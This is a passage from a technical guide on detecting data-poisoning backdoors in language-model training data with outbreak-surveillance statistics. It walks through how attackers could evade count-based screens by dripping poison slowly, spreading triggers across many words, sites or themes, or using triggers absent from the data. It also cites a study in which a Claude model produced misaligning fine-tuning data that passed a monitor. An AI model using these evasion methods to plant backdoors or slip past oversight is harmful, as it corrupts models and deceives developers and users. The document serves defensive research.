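The Farrington method, which C. Paddy Farrington and colleagues published in 1996, uses several years of counts. Unlike a week of data, these can show that a phrase becomes common every December or has been spreading slowly for years. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) calls it the method of choice at European public health institutes. The method has four steps.

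1. Fit a regression that predicts each past count from a long-term trend and the time of year: log μ_t = α + βt + season. The variance is φμ_t, where φ is at least 1 and allows for bursts.
2. Find past counts that are far above the fitted values, give them less weight and fit the regression again.
3. Predict the current count, and calculate a threshold that a normal count would exceed only rarely, for instance once in 200 weeks.
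4. Raise an alarm if the count is above the threshold. To rank the alarms, divide the count's excess over the prediction by the threshold's excess over the prediction.

The original method uses only the few weeks around the same date in each past year. *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2013), by Angela Noufaily and colleagues, revises it to use nearly all past weeks and divide the year into ten seasonal periods. The new version leaves out the most recent 26 weeks, so an outbreak that began recently can't raise its own baseline. It also reduces the weight of fewer past counts, because a count now loses weight only if its residual (its distance from the fitted value, in standard deviations and corrected for skew) is above 2.58, up from 1 in the original.

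Reducing the weight of past outbreaks could help a screener whose earlier batches may contain poison. New batches are compared with past ones, so poison in the past batches can hide a new attack. Suppose a phrase appeared in an average of 4 documents per batch across 51 weekly batches, but an attacker's first attempt put it in 40 documents in one other week. If we ignore trend and season, the ordinary fit gives an expected count of 4.7 and a threshold of about 19. The bad week has a residual of about 4.2. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* gives the weight as one divided by the squared residual, or about 0.06. Refitting with this weight lowers the expected count to 4.0 and the threshold to about 10. If the attacker returns with a batch that has 15 such documents, the count exceeds only the second threshold.

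This protection needs a long history. With only ten past batches, the bad week would inflate the estimated variation so much that its residual would be about 2.1, and it would keep its full weight. The protection also fails if the attacker has poisoned many of the past batches, because no single one then stands out.

Reducing too many weights causes false alarms, because it makes normal variation look smaller than it is. In *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016) compared the original method with two revised versions on 959 series of weekly disease counts from England and Wales. They separated apparent outbreaks from the background, moved them forward a year and added them back, so the researchers knew which weeks contained outbreaks. The original method gave false alarms in 1.63% of weeks without an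 outbreak and detected 57% of outbreaks. The revised versions gave false alarms in 0.76% and 0.87% of such weeks, and detected 51% and 53% of outbreaks.

### Delay against false alarms

An alarm's average run length is the average time until it goes off when nothing has changed. False alarms add up when a screener watches many phrases. If each of 100,000 phrases has a false alarm every ten years (3,652 days) on average, the screener will get 100,000 / 3,652, or about 27, false alarms a day.

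A higher alarm level reduces this number but delays detection of real attacks. The table uses the cumulative sum from the first example, with an allowance of 1, and assumes that every phrase follows a Poisson model with an expected count of 4. The last column gives the average delay if an attacker adds four documents a day and the sum starts at zero. The figures for levels 15 and 20 are approximate.

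| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm, per phrase | False alarms a day, 100,000 phrases | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 172 days | 580 | 3.3 days |
| 15 | 10 years | 27 | 5.7 days |
| 20 | 90 years | 3 | 7.3 days |

Raising the level from 8 to 20 cuts false alarms by a factor of nearly 200 but delays detection by four days. At level 20, the attacker would place about 29 documents before the alarm. That is far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for their pretraining attack, but their German backdoor sometimes needed only 20 examples in fine-tuning data. The screener should therefore hold new fine-tuning data for a week or two before using it.

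The screener may also want to limit the share of alarms that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that this conflicts with having a finite average time to a false alarm. Even if no phrase has changed, a detector with a finite average time to a false alarm, however long, will eventually raise one. If the screener reports at that moment, every alarm on the list is false. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, limit the false share on each fixed date for many cumulative sums. This doesn't remove the problem, because the screener chooses when to report after seeing the data.

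Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead limit the error divided by the expected length of monitoring. A screener who accepts an expected false share of 10% over an average of 100 days would set the limit at 0.001 per day. If nothing changes, the average wait for the first false alarm among all the phrases is then at least 1,000 days. However, flagging a phrase requires stronger evidence, so real attacks take longer to detect.

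### Results on disease data

The published evaluations of these alarms use real or simulated health data. None of the figures here was measured on poisoned text.

Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested 21 methods on simulated weekly counts. These are the results for five of them.

| Method | Outbreak-free weeks with an alarm | Outbreaks detected |
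|---|---|---|
| Revised Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| C1 | 6.9% | 66.3% |
| C2 | 8.5% | 68.0% |
| Cumulative sum with regression | 44.2% | 84.4% |

They concluded that no method was good enough for a large surveillance system. Even the revised Farrington method, with a false alarm rate of 1.0%, would produce 1,000 false alarms a week if used to monitor 100,000 phrases. However, the simulated outbreaks were often small, and a poisoning attack on a rare phrase would cause a much larger jump relative to normal variation.

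The cumulative sum probably did poorly because its default settings have a low alarm level. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) applied the cumulative sum to the errors of a prediction model and found it significantly better than C1, C2 and C3 in every scenario.

The time unit of the counts also affects detection speed. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues compared the revised Farrington method, run on seven-day totals, with a regression built for daily counts (*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, 2019). The daily method typically detected simulated outbreaks two or three days sooner, but it gave false alarms on 4.7% of days without an outbreak, compared with 1.9% for the revised Farrington method.

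In real use, all of a surveillance system's alarms may be false. During the 2010 World Exposition in Shanghai, a system that tracked seven groups of symptoms at 21 hospitals raised 191 alarms in 184 days. Its alarm threshold was only two standard deviations above the previous week's mean. Health officials checked every alarm and confirmed no outbreaks, according to Ye, Li and colleagues (2016), in *SCM*.

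### News events and software changes

After an earthquake, counts of the town's name, the word "aftershock" and dozens of related phrases all jump on the same day across hundreds of unconnected websites, then fall over the following weeks. The screener can dismiss an alarm if the target behaviour is no more common than usual in documents containing the phrase. The screener should check this for every alarm, because an attacker could use the town's name as a trigger in the same week.

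A software change produces a different pattern. A new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, might keep "don't" as one token where the old one made two. The counts of thousands of phrases would then drop to zero overnight in every source, and thousands of new phrases would appear. The screener can confirm the cause by recounting an old batch with the new tokenizer and checking for the same jumps. A new crawler that starts collecting comment sections would cause a permanent rise in phrases typical of comments. The screener can check for this by running the old and new crawlers on the same pages for a few days.

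Disease counts can also rise because more people are tested. Salmon and colleagues describe a rise in German reports of campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, during a 2011 outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. The rise probably came from doctors testing more patients with stomach illness. The German system records only positive tests, so nobody could adjust for the extra testing. A screener should therefore record how many pages the crawler visited and how many documents each filter removed, as well as the final counts.

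### The slow drip

An attacker can avoid a sudden jump by adding poison gradually. Suppose the attacker adds one document a day in the first week, two a day in the second, and so on up to eight a day in the eighth, for a total of 252 poisoned documents. The daily count of the phrase triples from 4 to 12, but C2's baseline rises with it, so the count averages less than one document above the baseline. C2 will therefore raise hardly more alarms than it would by chance.

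A cumulative sum that keeps the original expected count of 4 does much better. At level 15 it would usually raise an alarm by the end of the third week, when the attacker has placed 42 documents. The revised Farrington method should also catch this attack, because it leaves the last 26 weeks out of its baseline. If the attacker keeps adding documents for more than 26 weeks, the early ones enter the baseline, and the regression can fit them as an ordinary upward trend.

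The worst case is an attack that began before screening started. *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system* (Muscatello, Churches and colleagues, 2005) describes an emergency-department system that the New South Wales health department set up for the 2003 Rugby World Cup with only a few weeks of earlier data. The system couldn't automatically identify two known outbreaks that were already in progress. Poisoned examples that were already arriving slowly when screening began would look normal in the same way.

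Taking the expected count from an older reference corpus avoids this but causes false alarms for newer names. The screener should also repeat the ordinary phrase screen on everything collected so far, because the total count is the same whether the poison arrived in a day or over a year.

### When dates carry no information

All these alarms depend on the order the data arrived in. Many datasets reach the screener already shuffled, and shuffling spreads a sudden burst of poisoned documents evenly through the data. If 250 poisoned documents arrived in one week and the dataset's makers then shuffled everything into 100 files, each file would contain about two or three of them. A single fine-tuning upload may also have no meaningful order, although a series of uploads from one customer does.

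Other datasets have only a collection date. The first crawl of an old forum can give ten years of posts the same date. That date helps find a bad delivery of data, but not a sudden burst of posts.

A quick test of the dates is to plot the count over time of a phrase with a known starting date, such as the name of a hurricane or a newly released film. If the count is as high before the event as after it, the dates are useless for these alarms.

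## When the attacker spreads the trigger thinly

All of these methods flag a phrase, website or week whose count is too high. An attacker can keep each count low by spreading the poison over many trigger words, many sources and dates, combinations of individually harmless words, or a theme or style with no fixed words. Each kind of spreading weakens different statistics, so each needs its own remedy. The text examples in this section are invented unless attributed to a study.

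### Many trigger words

Tests of single words lose power when the attacker divides the same poisoned documents among several triggers. Suppose a dataset contains 10 million different words, half of its documents show the behaviour, and 250 documents are poisoned. Each poisoned document contains one of m trigger words, and each trigger word appears in 250/m poisoned documents and nowhere else.

Under the Bonferroni limit worked out earlier for 10 million tests, the screen flags a trigger word only if it appears in at least 30 of the poisoned documents. If the attacker divides those documents among eight trigger words, each word gets about 31 and the screen flags them all, but with nine words each gets about 28 and it flags none.

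Testing groups of words recovers some of the lost statistical power, because the trigger words still account for 250 documents between them.

1. Take any harmless group of words that occurs in 250 documents. The chance that all 250 show the behaviour is 0.5^250, or about 5.5 × 10^−76. For a group with more documents, the chance is smaller still.
2. Count the possible groups of m words. There are C(10,000,000, m) of them, which is roughly 10^(7m) / m!.
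3. Multiply the two numbers. The chance that at least one harmless group looks as suspicious as the trigger group can't exceed this product. Statisticians call this the union bound, and the Bonferroni correction rests on the same reasoning.
4. Raise an alarm if the product is at most 1%.

| Trigger words | Documents per word | Found singly? | Possible groups | Upper limit on the chance of a false alarm |
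|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31 | Yes | 2.5 × 10^51 | 1.4 × 10^−24 |
| 9 | 28 | No | 2.8 × 10^57 | 1.5 × 10^−18 |
| 11 | 23 | No | 2.5 × 10^69 | 0.0000014 |
| 12 | 21 | No | 2.1 × 10^75 | 1.2 |

Testing groups therefore works for up to 11 trigger words. With 12 or more there is no guarantee, because the upper limit on the probability is above 1 and so doesn't rule out any value.

The result assumes that documents are independent, that the screener has removed near-copies, and that no harmless word is really associated with the behaviour. It also depends heavily on the base rate and on how often people use the trigger words innocently. The next table repeats the calculation for two other cases.

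| Case | Most trigger words found singly | Most found as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate 50%, no innocent uses | 8 | 11 |
| Base rate 50%, as many innocent uses as poisoned ones | 3 | 4 |
| Base rate 1%, no innocent uses | 50 | 91 |

Narrowing the behaviour helps far more than testing groups. A screener who can replace a label shared by half the documents with a behaviour found in only 1% of them should do that first.

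The screener can search the 10^69 groups without testing each one, by listing the words whose documents all show the behaviour, sorting them by number of documents, and adding up the counts for the top 11. If the trigger words also have innocent uses, the screener can use the ranking method behind fast subset scanning, which works similarly. If a thesaurus already puts all the trigger words on one branch of a tree, about 30 documents in total are enough to detect that branch.

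Detection may still be possible with 12 or more words, because the calculation gives only a sufficient condition. The union bound counts every possible group of words, but most groups of 12 occur in far fewer than 250 documents. Suppose half the 10 million words occur in one document, a sixth in two, and in general 10,000,000 / (n(n + 1)) words occur in exactly n. We would then expect only about 0.04 harmless words to occur in 20 or more documents that all show the behaviour by chance, so 12 trigger words with about 21 documents each would be obvious.

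If the attacker used twenty trigger words, each would appear in 12 or 13 documents. By chance, about 28 harmless words would also appear in at least 12 documents and only in documents that show the behaviour, so the screener would find about 48 such words. The probability of finding that many by chance is below 0.1%, which is good evidence that something is wrong, but the screener couldn't tell from the counts which 20 of the 48 words are triggers.

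### Higher Criticism

Higher Criticism is a general test for whether a set of p-values contains more moderately small ones than chance would produce. David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed it in 2004 from an idea of John Tukey's. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) adapts it to two tables of counts that may differ in a few unknown places. One intended use is public health surveillance, where a new threat may affect only a few of many symptom categories, and different ones each time. For text, the counts could come from a suspect dataset and a reference corpus, or from the examples with and without a behaviour.

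The test has three steps.

1. For each of the N words, calculate a binomial p-value for how its occurrences divide between the two tables.
2. Sort the p-values from the smallest, π₍₁₎, to the largest.
3. For each position i in the first tenth or so of the list, calculate the expression below. The largest value is the Higher Criticism score.

√N × (i/N − π₍ᵢ₎) / √(π₍ᵢ₎(1 − π₍ᵢ₎))

Here i/N is the share of words with p-values up to π₍ᵢ₎, and π₍ᵢ₎ is the share expected by chance. The expression measures how far the first share exceeds the second, in standard deviations. Suppose the smallest p-value among 1,000 words is 0.0004 and the 25th smallest is 0.01. A Bonferroni test at the 1% level flags no words, because its threshold is 0.00001. But 25 words have p-values up to 0.01, compared with the 10 expected by chance, so the score is at least 4.8.

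Donoho and Kipnis describe each possible attack with two numbers. The rarity β sets how many words have altered frequencies: N^(1 − β) of them. The strength r sets how far each altered word moves. If a word's expected count is λ and λ is large, its count rises or falls by about:

√(2r × ln N × λ)

With 10 million words and a rarity of 0.6, the attacker alters about 630 words. At a strength of 0.20, a word expected to occur 1,000 times occurs about 920 or 1,080 times instead.

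A curve called the phase boundary separates the attacks that the test can detect from those it can't. As the number of words grows, the test's error rates fall to zero for attacks above the curve, and the test becomes useless for attacks below it. When counts are high, the boundary is:

- r = 2(β − ½) for β between 0.5 and 0.75
- r = 2(1 − √(1 − β))² for β above 0.75

A test that looks only at the smallest p-value, as the Bonferroni correction does, follows the second formula over the whole range. At a rarity of 0.6, Higher Criticism detects attacks of strength 0.20 or more, while the smallest-p-value test needs a strength of about 0.27. In the example, the count of a word expected 1,000 times has to change by about 80 for Higher Criticism to detect the attack, and by about 93 for the other test. At a rarity of 0.75 or more (56 or fewer altered words out of 10 million), Higher Criticism has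 no advantage. Donoho and Kipnis ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, using tables with 100,000 categories, and the results supported the predicted curves.

Trigger words usually have low counts, which changes the boundary. It becomes r = 2(1 + √2)(β − ½) for a rarity β up to about 0.92, and an altered word gains about ½ × r × ln N occurrences. For 20 trigger words among 10 million, β is 0.81 and the boundary is r = 1.52, or about 12.2 documents per word. The attack with 20 trigger words has 12.5 documents per word, just inside the detectable region. This agrees with the direct count of 48 words against 28. Donoho and Kipnis suspect that another test would do better when counts are very low.

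Both boundaries describe what happens as the number of words grows without limit, and they make triggers look easier to detect than they are in real datasets. With 10 million words, a rarity of 0.6 and a strength of exactly 0.20, the excess of small p-values is at most about 0.4 standard deviations, which is too small to notice.

### Knowing that two corpora differ, but not where

Identifying which words were altered takes a much stronger signal than detecting that some were. Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, calculate how much stronger it must be when the z-scores are independent. The table shows their limits, and Donoho and Kipnis's limits for high counts, as the typical z-score of an altered word. It again assumes 10 million words, about 630 of them altered.

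| Task | z-score needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a difference with Higher Criticism | 1.8 |
| Detect a difference from the smallest p-value | 2.1 |
| Find most of the altered words | 4.4 |
| Find all of them | 9.3 |

Below 4.4, no method makes fewer mistakes overall than flagging nothing, if a missed word and a false alarm count equally.

Suppose a larger and fainter attack shifts 5,000 of 10 million words by a z-score of 2 each. A Bonferroni test would find 0.1 of them on average. If the screener instead listed every word with a z-score above 3.5 or below −3.5, the list would contain about 4,980 words, compared with about 4,650 expected by chance. That excess is nearly five standard deviations, so the corpora clearly differ. But only about one in 15 of the listed words is altered, and the list leaves out more than 90% of the altered words.

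Kipnis finds the p-value at which the score is highest and returns every word with a p-value no larger than that. This list is a reasonable place to start when the signal is strong. When the signal is weak, it would probably be more productive to read the documents that contain many of the listed words than to examine the words one by one.

The bigger problem in practice is that two harmless corpora also differ. Higher Criticism would give a very high score to a pair like Mildenberger's parliamentary debates from different decades. To deal with this, Kipnis scores each known document against the rest of its own corpus and ranks the document in question among those scores. A screener could do the same with deliveries from one contractor. If the newest delivery scores higher than each of 99 trusted ones, the p-value is 1 in 100, whatever the distribution of word counts. However, it could still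 score highest because the contractor changed topics.

A large reference corpus also makes the test more sensitive. If the corpus is large enough to show the normal rate of every word almost exactly, the boundary for high counts halves, from 0.20 to 0.10 at a rarity of 0.6. No one appears to have published a test of Higher Criticism on poisoned text.

### Many sources and dates

Spreading poison across many websites weakens scans of single sites, and spreading it over time weakens alarms for sudden jumps, but neither changes the total count of a trigger phrase in the corpus. Spreading it across sites is realistic because the comment sections that Graf and colleagues studied belong to many unrelated sites. Planted comments could reach 0.13% of web-archive pages, which is about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia supplies in Dolma 3, a large public training corpus.

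Screeners need another approach if they have no phrase to count and can only see how many documents on each site show a behaviour. Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024), in *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection*, compute a change-detection statistic, such as a cumulative sum, for each stream of data. At each time step they convert these statistics into p-values and combine the p-values with Higher Criticism. The method then lists the streams most likely to have changed. In their simulations, it usually detected changes confined to a few streams better than other methods did.

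They also give a formula for the delay. If the rarity β is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the change shifts the mean without altering the variance, the delay is:

(β − ½) / r, rounded up to a whole number of time steps

As before, N^(1 − β) of the N streams change, and each shifts by √(2r × ln N) standard deviations. In the limit of many streams, no method based on the same single-stream statistics can detect the change faster.

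Suppose a screener watches 10,000 websites, each with about 10 documents a week that show the behaviour. An attacker adds an average of 1.6 poisoned documents a week to each of 40 sites, which raises each site's weekly count by half a standard deviation. The rarity is 0.6 and the strength is about 0.014, so the formula gives a delay of eight weeks. The attack would be almost invisible in the weekly total for all sites, because it adds 63 documents to a total that typically varies by 316.

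By the eighth week, however, the attacker has placed about 500 documents, twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their pretraining attack. The formula also assumes that the streams are independent, follow a bell curve and all change at the same moment. Combining weak alarms from many sites works better than watching each site alone, but much less well than counting the phrase.

### Innocent words in combination

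An attacker can use a trigger that requires two ordinary words in the same document. Counts of single words then lose almost all their power to detect the trigger, because each word appears in so many clean documents. Suppose each word occurs in 1% of a corpus of 260 million documents, independently of the other, and 1% of all documents show the behaviour.

| What the screener counts, together with the behaviour | Expected | Added by 250 poisoned documents | Excess in standard deviations |
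|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two words | 26,000 | 250 | 1.6 |
| Both words | 260 | 250 | 15.5 |

Counting pairs restores statistical power, and correcting for the extra tests takes surprisingly few additional documents. Ten million words form about 50 trillion pairs. With a Bonferroni correction for all of them, a pair found only in documents with the behaviour must appear in 53 documents to be detected at a base rate of one half, or in eight at a base rate of 1%. The calculation for groups of trigger words also applies to combinations. If 250 documents contain the same combination of words, all of them show the behaviour, and no other document contains that combination, the union bound guarantees detection for combinations of up to 11 words at a base rate of one half.

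The difficulty is the amount of computation, since a document with 300 different words contains 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. Two shortcuts reduce the work for pairs. A pair can't occur in more documents than its rarer word does, so a screener looking for pairs in at least 50 documents can skip every word found in fewer than 50. The screener can also start with the documents that show the behaviour and look up expected counts only for pairs that are common there. If 1% of documents show the behaviour, this reduces the first pass from about 12 trillion pairs to about 120 billion. The correction must still cover all 50 trillion possible pairs, because the screener chose which pairs to examine after seeing the behaviour.

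Counting every combination of words is probably practical only for pairs and triples, because larger combinations quickly require too much computation. Words on the same topic also occur together far more often than they would if they were independent, so the screener should compare behaviour in documents that contain both words with behaviour in documents that contain only one of them.

### A theme or style with no fixed words

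Counts of words, phrases and combinations can all fail when the trigger is a theme. For example, Draganov and colleagues' word filter completely missed a poisoned set about Israeli dishes. Counting topic labels can restore the power to detect such a trigger if the topics are narrow enough.

Suppose 250 poisoned documents share a theme, in the same corpus of 260 million documents with a 1% base rate. If a topic model divides the corpus into 100 equal topics, about 26,000 documents in the poisoned documents' topic would show the behaviour by chance, and the 250 extra are an excess of only 1.6 standard deviations. With 10,000 topics, the expected number falls to 260 and the excess rises to 15.5 standard deviations. But narrow topics may split the poisoned documents between them, so it makes sense to count at several levels of topic detail and correct for all the tests.

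Detecting a style requires measurements such as sentence length, the share of questions or the use of old-fashioned verb forms, instead of topic labels. The nonparametric scan described earlier can then look for documents that are unusual in the same ways. But someone has to choose the measurements, and the scan can't find a style that none of them capture. Adding thousands of measurements to be safe would mostly turn up harmless differences between authors.

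### Does a backdoor have to leave a count?

One hopeful argument is that, however the attacker spreads the trigger, a model can learn a backdoor only if the training data repeats it often enough, so any trigger that works should also appear often enough for a screener to find it by counting.

Recent experiments partly support this. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer only in German. In these poisoned examples, the request came from a user called Michael. After training on a mix of these and clean examples, a model answered in German when a prompt mentioned Michael and in English otherwise. One model, Qwen3-8B, needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn this, even among 100,000 clean ones. When the researchers removed the names from the training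 data, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tested.

But none of the lists contained a German word, so a screener who scored "Michael" against German text would find no examples with both. The screener would see only that a common first name occurs somewhat too often, and most lists of suspects are full of harmless excesses like that. The argument guarantees a count for the trigger, but not for the trigger together with the behaviour, and these screens get most of their power from the behaviour.

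The same experiments show that the effect of poisoned examples can depend on the clean data around them. Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone. With 100,000 clean lists added, it did so for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. Clarke and colleagues also found the effect with a harmful behaviour. They trained a model on examples of cheating on graded tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. Under that instruction, the model then gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the training examples were of this kind and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%.

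They suggest a simple explanation. In the poisoned examples the trigger always comes with the same task, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with the behaviour, and training favours the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger settle the question. In their regression model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

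Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 alone and L = 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean ones. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed about 0.06 however much clean data there is, so the model also predicts a minimum number of poisoned examples. The model doesn't explain why another small language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

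A screener who trains a test model on a suspicious batch by itself can therefore wrongly clear the batch. The result also qualifies Draganov and colleagues' earlier finding that trusted clean data weakens a hidden preference, because clean data can strengthen a backdoor if it closely resembles the poisoned examples but lacks the trigger. Unrelated instruction data had a smaller effect on the cheating behaviour and none on the German one. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as unusual templates, before mixing data, but they haven't tested this. Their experiments cover only a small image classifier and the fine-tuning of two small language models.

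Screens that read each example for harmful content can be beaten by an attacker who practises against them. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model produce fine-tuning data meant to make a small research model misaligned while getting past a monitor much like Anthropic's production one. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The test was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences. The test didn't involve counting phrases, but a supplier who could submit data repeatedly and see which phrases a count flagged could practise in the same way, so screeners should keep their thresholds and lists of suspect phrases private.

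The pretraining attack of Hu and colleagues shows that a document can teach a behaviour without containing an example of it. Some of their poisoned documents demonstrated the behaviour in a conversation, and others stated the association between trigger and command as a fact. For the ordinary-looking trigger, the statements produced the 93% success rate given earlier, while the demonstrations produced only 3.2%. A classifier that marks only demonstrations would miss the more effective documents. In this attack the command is fixed, so its occurrences could still be counted. But if the behaviour were refusal, a document could say that assistants refuse certain requests without containing a refusal, so the classifier should also mark descriptions of a behaviour.

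Some developers use a language model to rephrase web text before training on it, which makes such statements harder to count. When Graf and colleagues tested rephrasing, it removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. A claim that survives in many wordings has no single phrase to count, so the screener would have to group documents by what they assert.

The hopeful argument is false if taken literally. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt. Neither appeared in the training data, so searching the data for the prompt would have found nothing. They poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens, using text optimised to have this effect indirectly. They wanted to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, and they could detect the secret in a finished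 model with a p-value below 10^−55.

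## Checking whether a flagged phrase is a real trigger

A screen produces a list of phrases that occur with a behaviour more often than expected. Drug-safety specialists call the equivalent result a signal of disproportionate reporting. Cutroneo and colleagues distinguish it from a signal of suspected causality, which needs enough evidence to justify an investigation, and from a risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Counts can show that refusals are 40 times more common than expected with a phrase, but they cannot establish that a model trained on the data will refuse 70% of requests containing that phrase, which is a claim about risk.

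*The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than two-thirds of researchers who published disproportionality studies overstated or misread their findings. The European Medicines Agency's *GVP Module IX* places five steps between detecting a signal and recommending action: validation, confirmation, prioritisation, analysis and assessment. Specialists check whether the association is already known, read the reports behind it, look for explanations other than the drug and seek evidence from other sources. Raschi, Khouri and Fusaroli reviewed 100 studies and found no agreement on the best way to make these checks, although combining several kinds of evidence makes a finding more credible.

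### Reading the documents

The screener should start by reading documents that contain both the phrase and the behaviour. About 30 are usually enough. Even if only a tenth of these documents are poisoned, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one.

Readers tend to find poisoned documents when they expect them, so a blind comparison is safer. The screener mixes the flagged documents with an equal number that show the same behaviour without the phrase, and hides a few words in each so that the reader can't tell the groups apart. The reader then judges whether each document has an ordinary reason for the behaviour. If the flagged documents contain refusals of requests for soup recipes, while the others contain refusals of requests for explosives, the phrase is worth investigating further.

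Reading examples one at a time can't rule out a phrase as a trigger, because each example of clean-label poison, such as the "tell me seriously" reviews, looks ordinary on its own. In such cases, it is more useful to check whether the phrase belongs in the sentence and whether it always appears in the same position.

Publicity is an innocent explanation for a flagged association, and it is easy to overlook. Up to 1998, VigiBase had one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999, after a fraudulent paper had claimed a link, it had 42 reports, when 0.4 were expected, as Fusaroli and colleagues recount. Similarly, web pages about a published attack may quote both its trigger and the resulting gibberish. A model could still learn the association from these pages, so the screener may want to remove them even though they are innocent.

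### Tracing the sources and checking other data

The screener should next find out who supplied the flagged documents and when. For web pages, an older archived copy shows whether the phrase was there before. It also helps to know whether the domain has changed owners, and whether the phrase is in the article or in a comment below it. For a fine-tuning set, the useful records show which worker supplied each example, which delivery it came in, and what instructions the worker received. Sixty examples from three accounts opened in the same week are more suspicious than 60 from long-standing contributors, but a phrase that comes from many sources can still be a trigger.

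Testing the association on held-out data, as described earlier, helps to rule out chance. Looking for it in a trusted collection of text from before the attack can also help to rule out an innocent cause. If the association appears there too, the phrase probably accompanies the behaviour in ordinary writing, which weakens the suspicion. This differs from drug safety, where finding the same association in another country's reports usually strengthens the suspicion.

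### Training models with and without the documents

A screener can test a flagged phrase by experiment, training one model with the suspicious documents and another without them. Drug-safety specialists can rarely test their suspicions this way, because they can't give people a drug just to see whether it harms them.

Take phrase A from the invented fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples. It occurs in 60 examples, 50 of them refusals. The screener fine-tunes copies of the same small model on four versions of the data, then gives each copy 200 new, harmless requests. Each request appears once unchanged, once with phrase A inserted and once with an unrelated phrase of similar length and frequency. The refusal rates might look like this:

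| Training data | Unchanged request | With phrase A | With the unrelated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 examples | 2% | 71% | 3% |
| Without the 60 flagged examples | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Without 60 other examples, 50 of them refusals | 2% | 69% | 3% |
| All examples, with phrase A deleted from the text | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The effect of the flagged examples is the rise that phrase A causes in the model trained on everything, minus the rise it causes in the model trained without them:

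effect = (71 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 68 percentage points

Removing 60 other examples checks whether losing any 50 refusals would have had the same effect. These examples should come from the same sources as the ones containing the phrase and have similar lengths. The version with the phrase deleted shows whether the model reacts to the phrase or to something else in the examples that contained it.

Training results also vary by chance, so the screener needs several runs of each version. If the flagged examples make no difference, there is a 1 in 252 chance that all five models trained with them react more strongly to the phrase than all five trained without them. With three runs of each, the chance is 1 in 20. To test many suspect phrases with fewer training runs, the screener can remove all their documents at once and then insert each phrase separately into the new requests.

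### Choosing prompts and control phrases

Control phrases that closely resemble the suspect phrase can be misleading because they may set off the backdoor too. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random parts of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Phrases related to the trigger in meaning can also set it off. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the response up to 97% of the time.

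A flagged phrase may still be a trigger even if a close variant also causes refusals. It makes sense to test several control phrases: one that shares a word with the flagged phrase, one on the same topic, and one that is unrelated. If the unrelated phrase also causes refusals, the model may refuse anything odd.

The new requests should resemble the flagged documents, with the phrase in its usual position, because an effect can be limited to one setting. For example, VigiBase has fewer reports of hepatitis with the antibiotic ceftriaxone than expected overall (297 against 350), but more than expected among patients aged 75 or over (89 against 47).

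| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The phrase works only in models trained on the flagged documents | These documents teach the association |
| The phrase works in both models | Other documents teach it too, or the starting model already had it |
| Removing the other 60 examples weakens the effect just as much | The flagged documents may not be the cause |
| The phrase has no effect in any model | The phrase is harmless, or this model did not learn the backdoor |

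Even a clear positive result doesn't show that anyone planted the phrase. As Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out in an online summary of their work, a model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor, though it is harmless. The screener still has to judge whether the behaviour is a reasonable response to the phrase.

### When a small model shows nothing

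*ToxScreen* is a collection of about 800 backdoored models, built to test methods for finding triggers. For each attack, Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples, which allows the same comparison as above. The poisoned examples were usually 10% of the data. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each behaviour and model size.

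| Target behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
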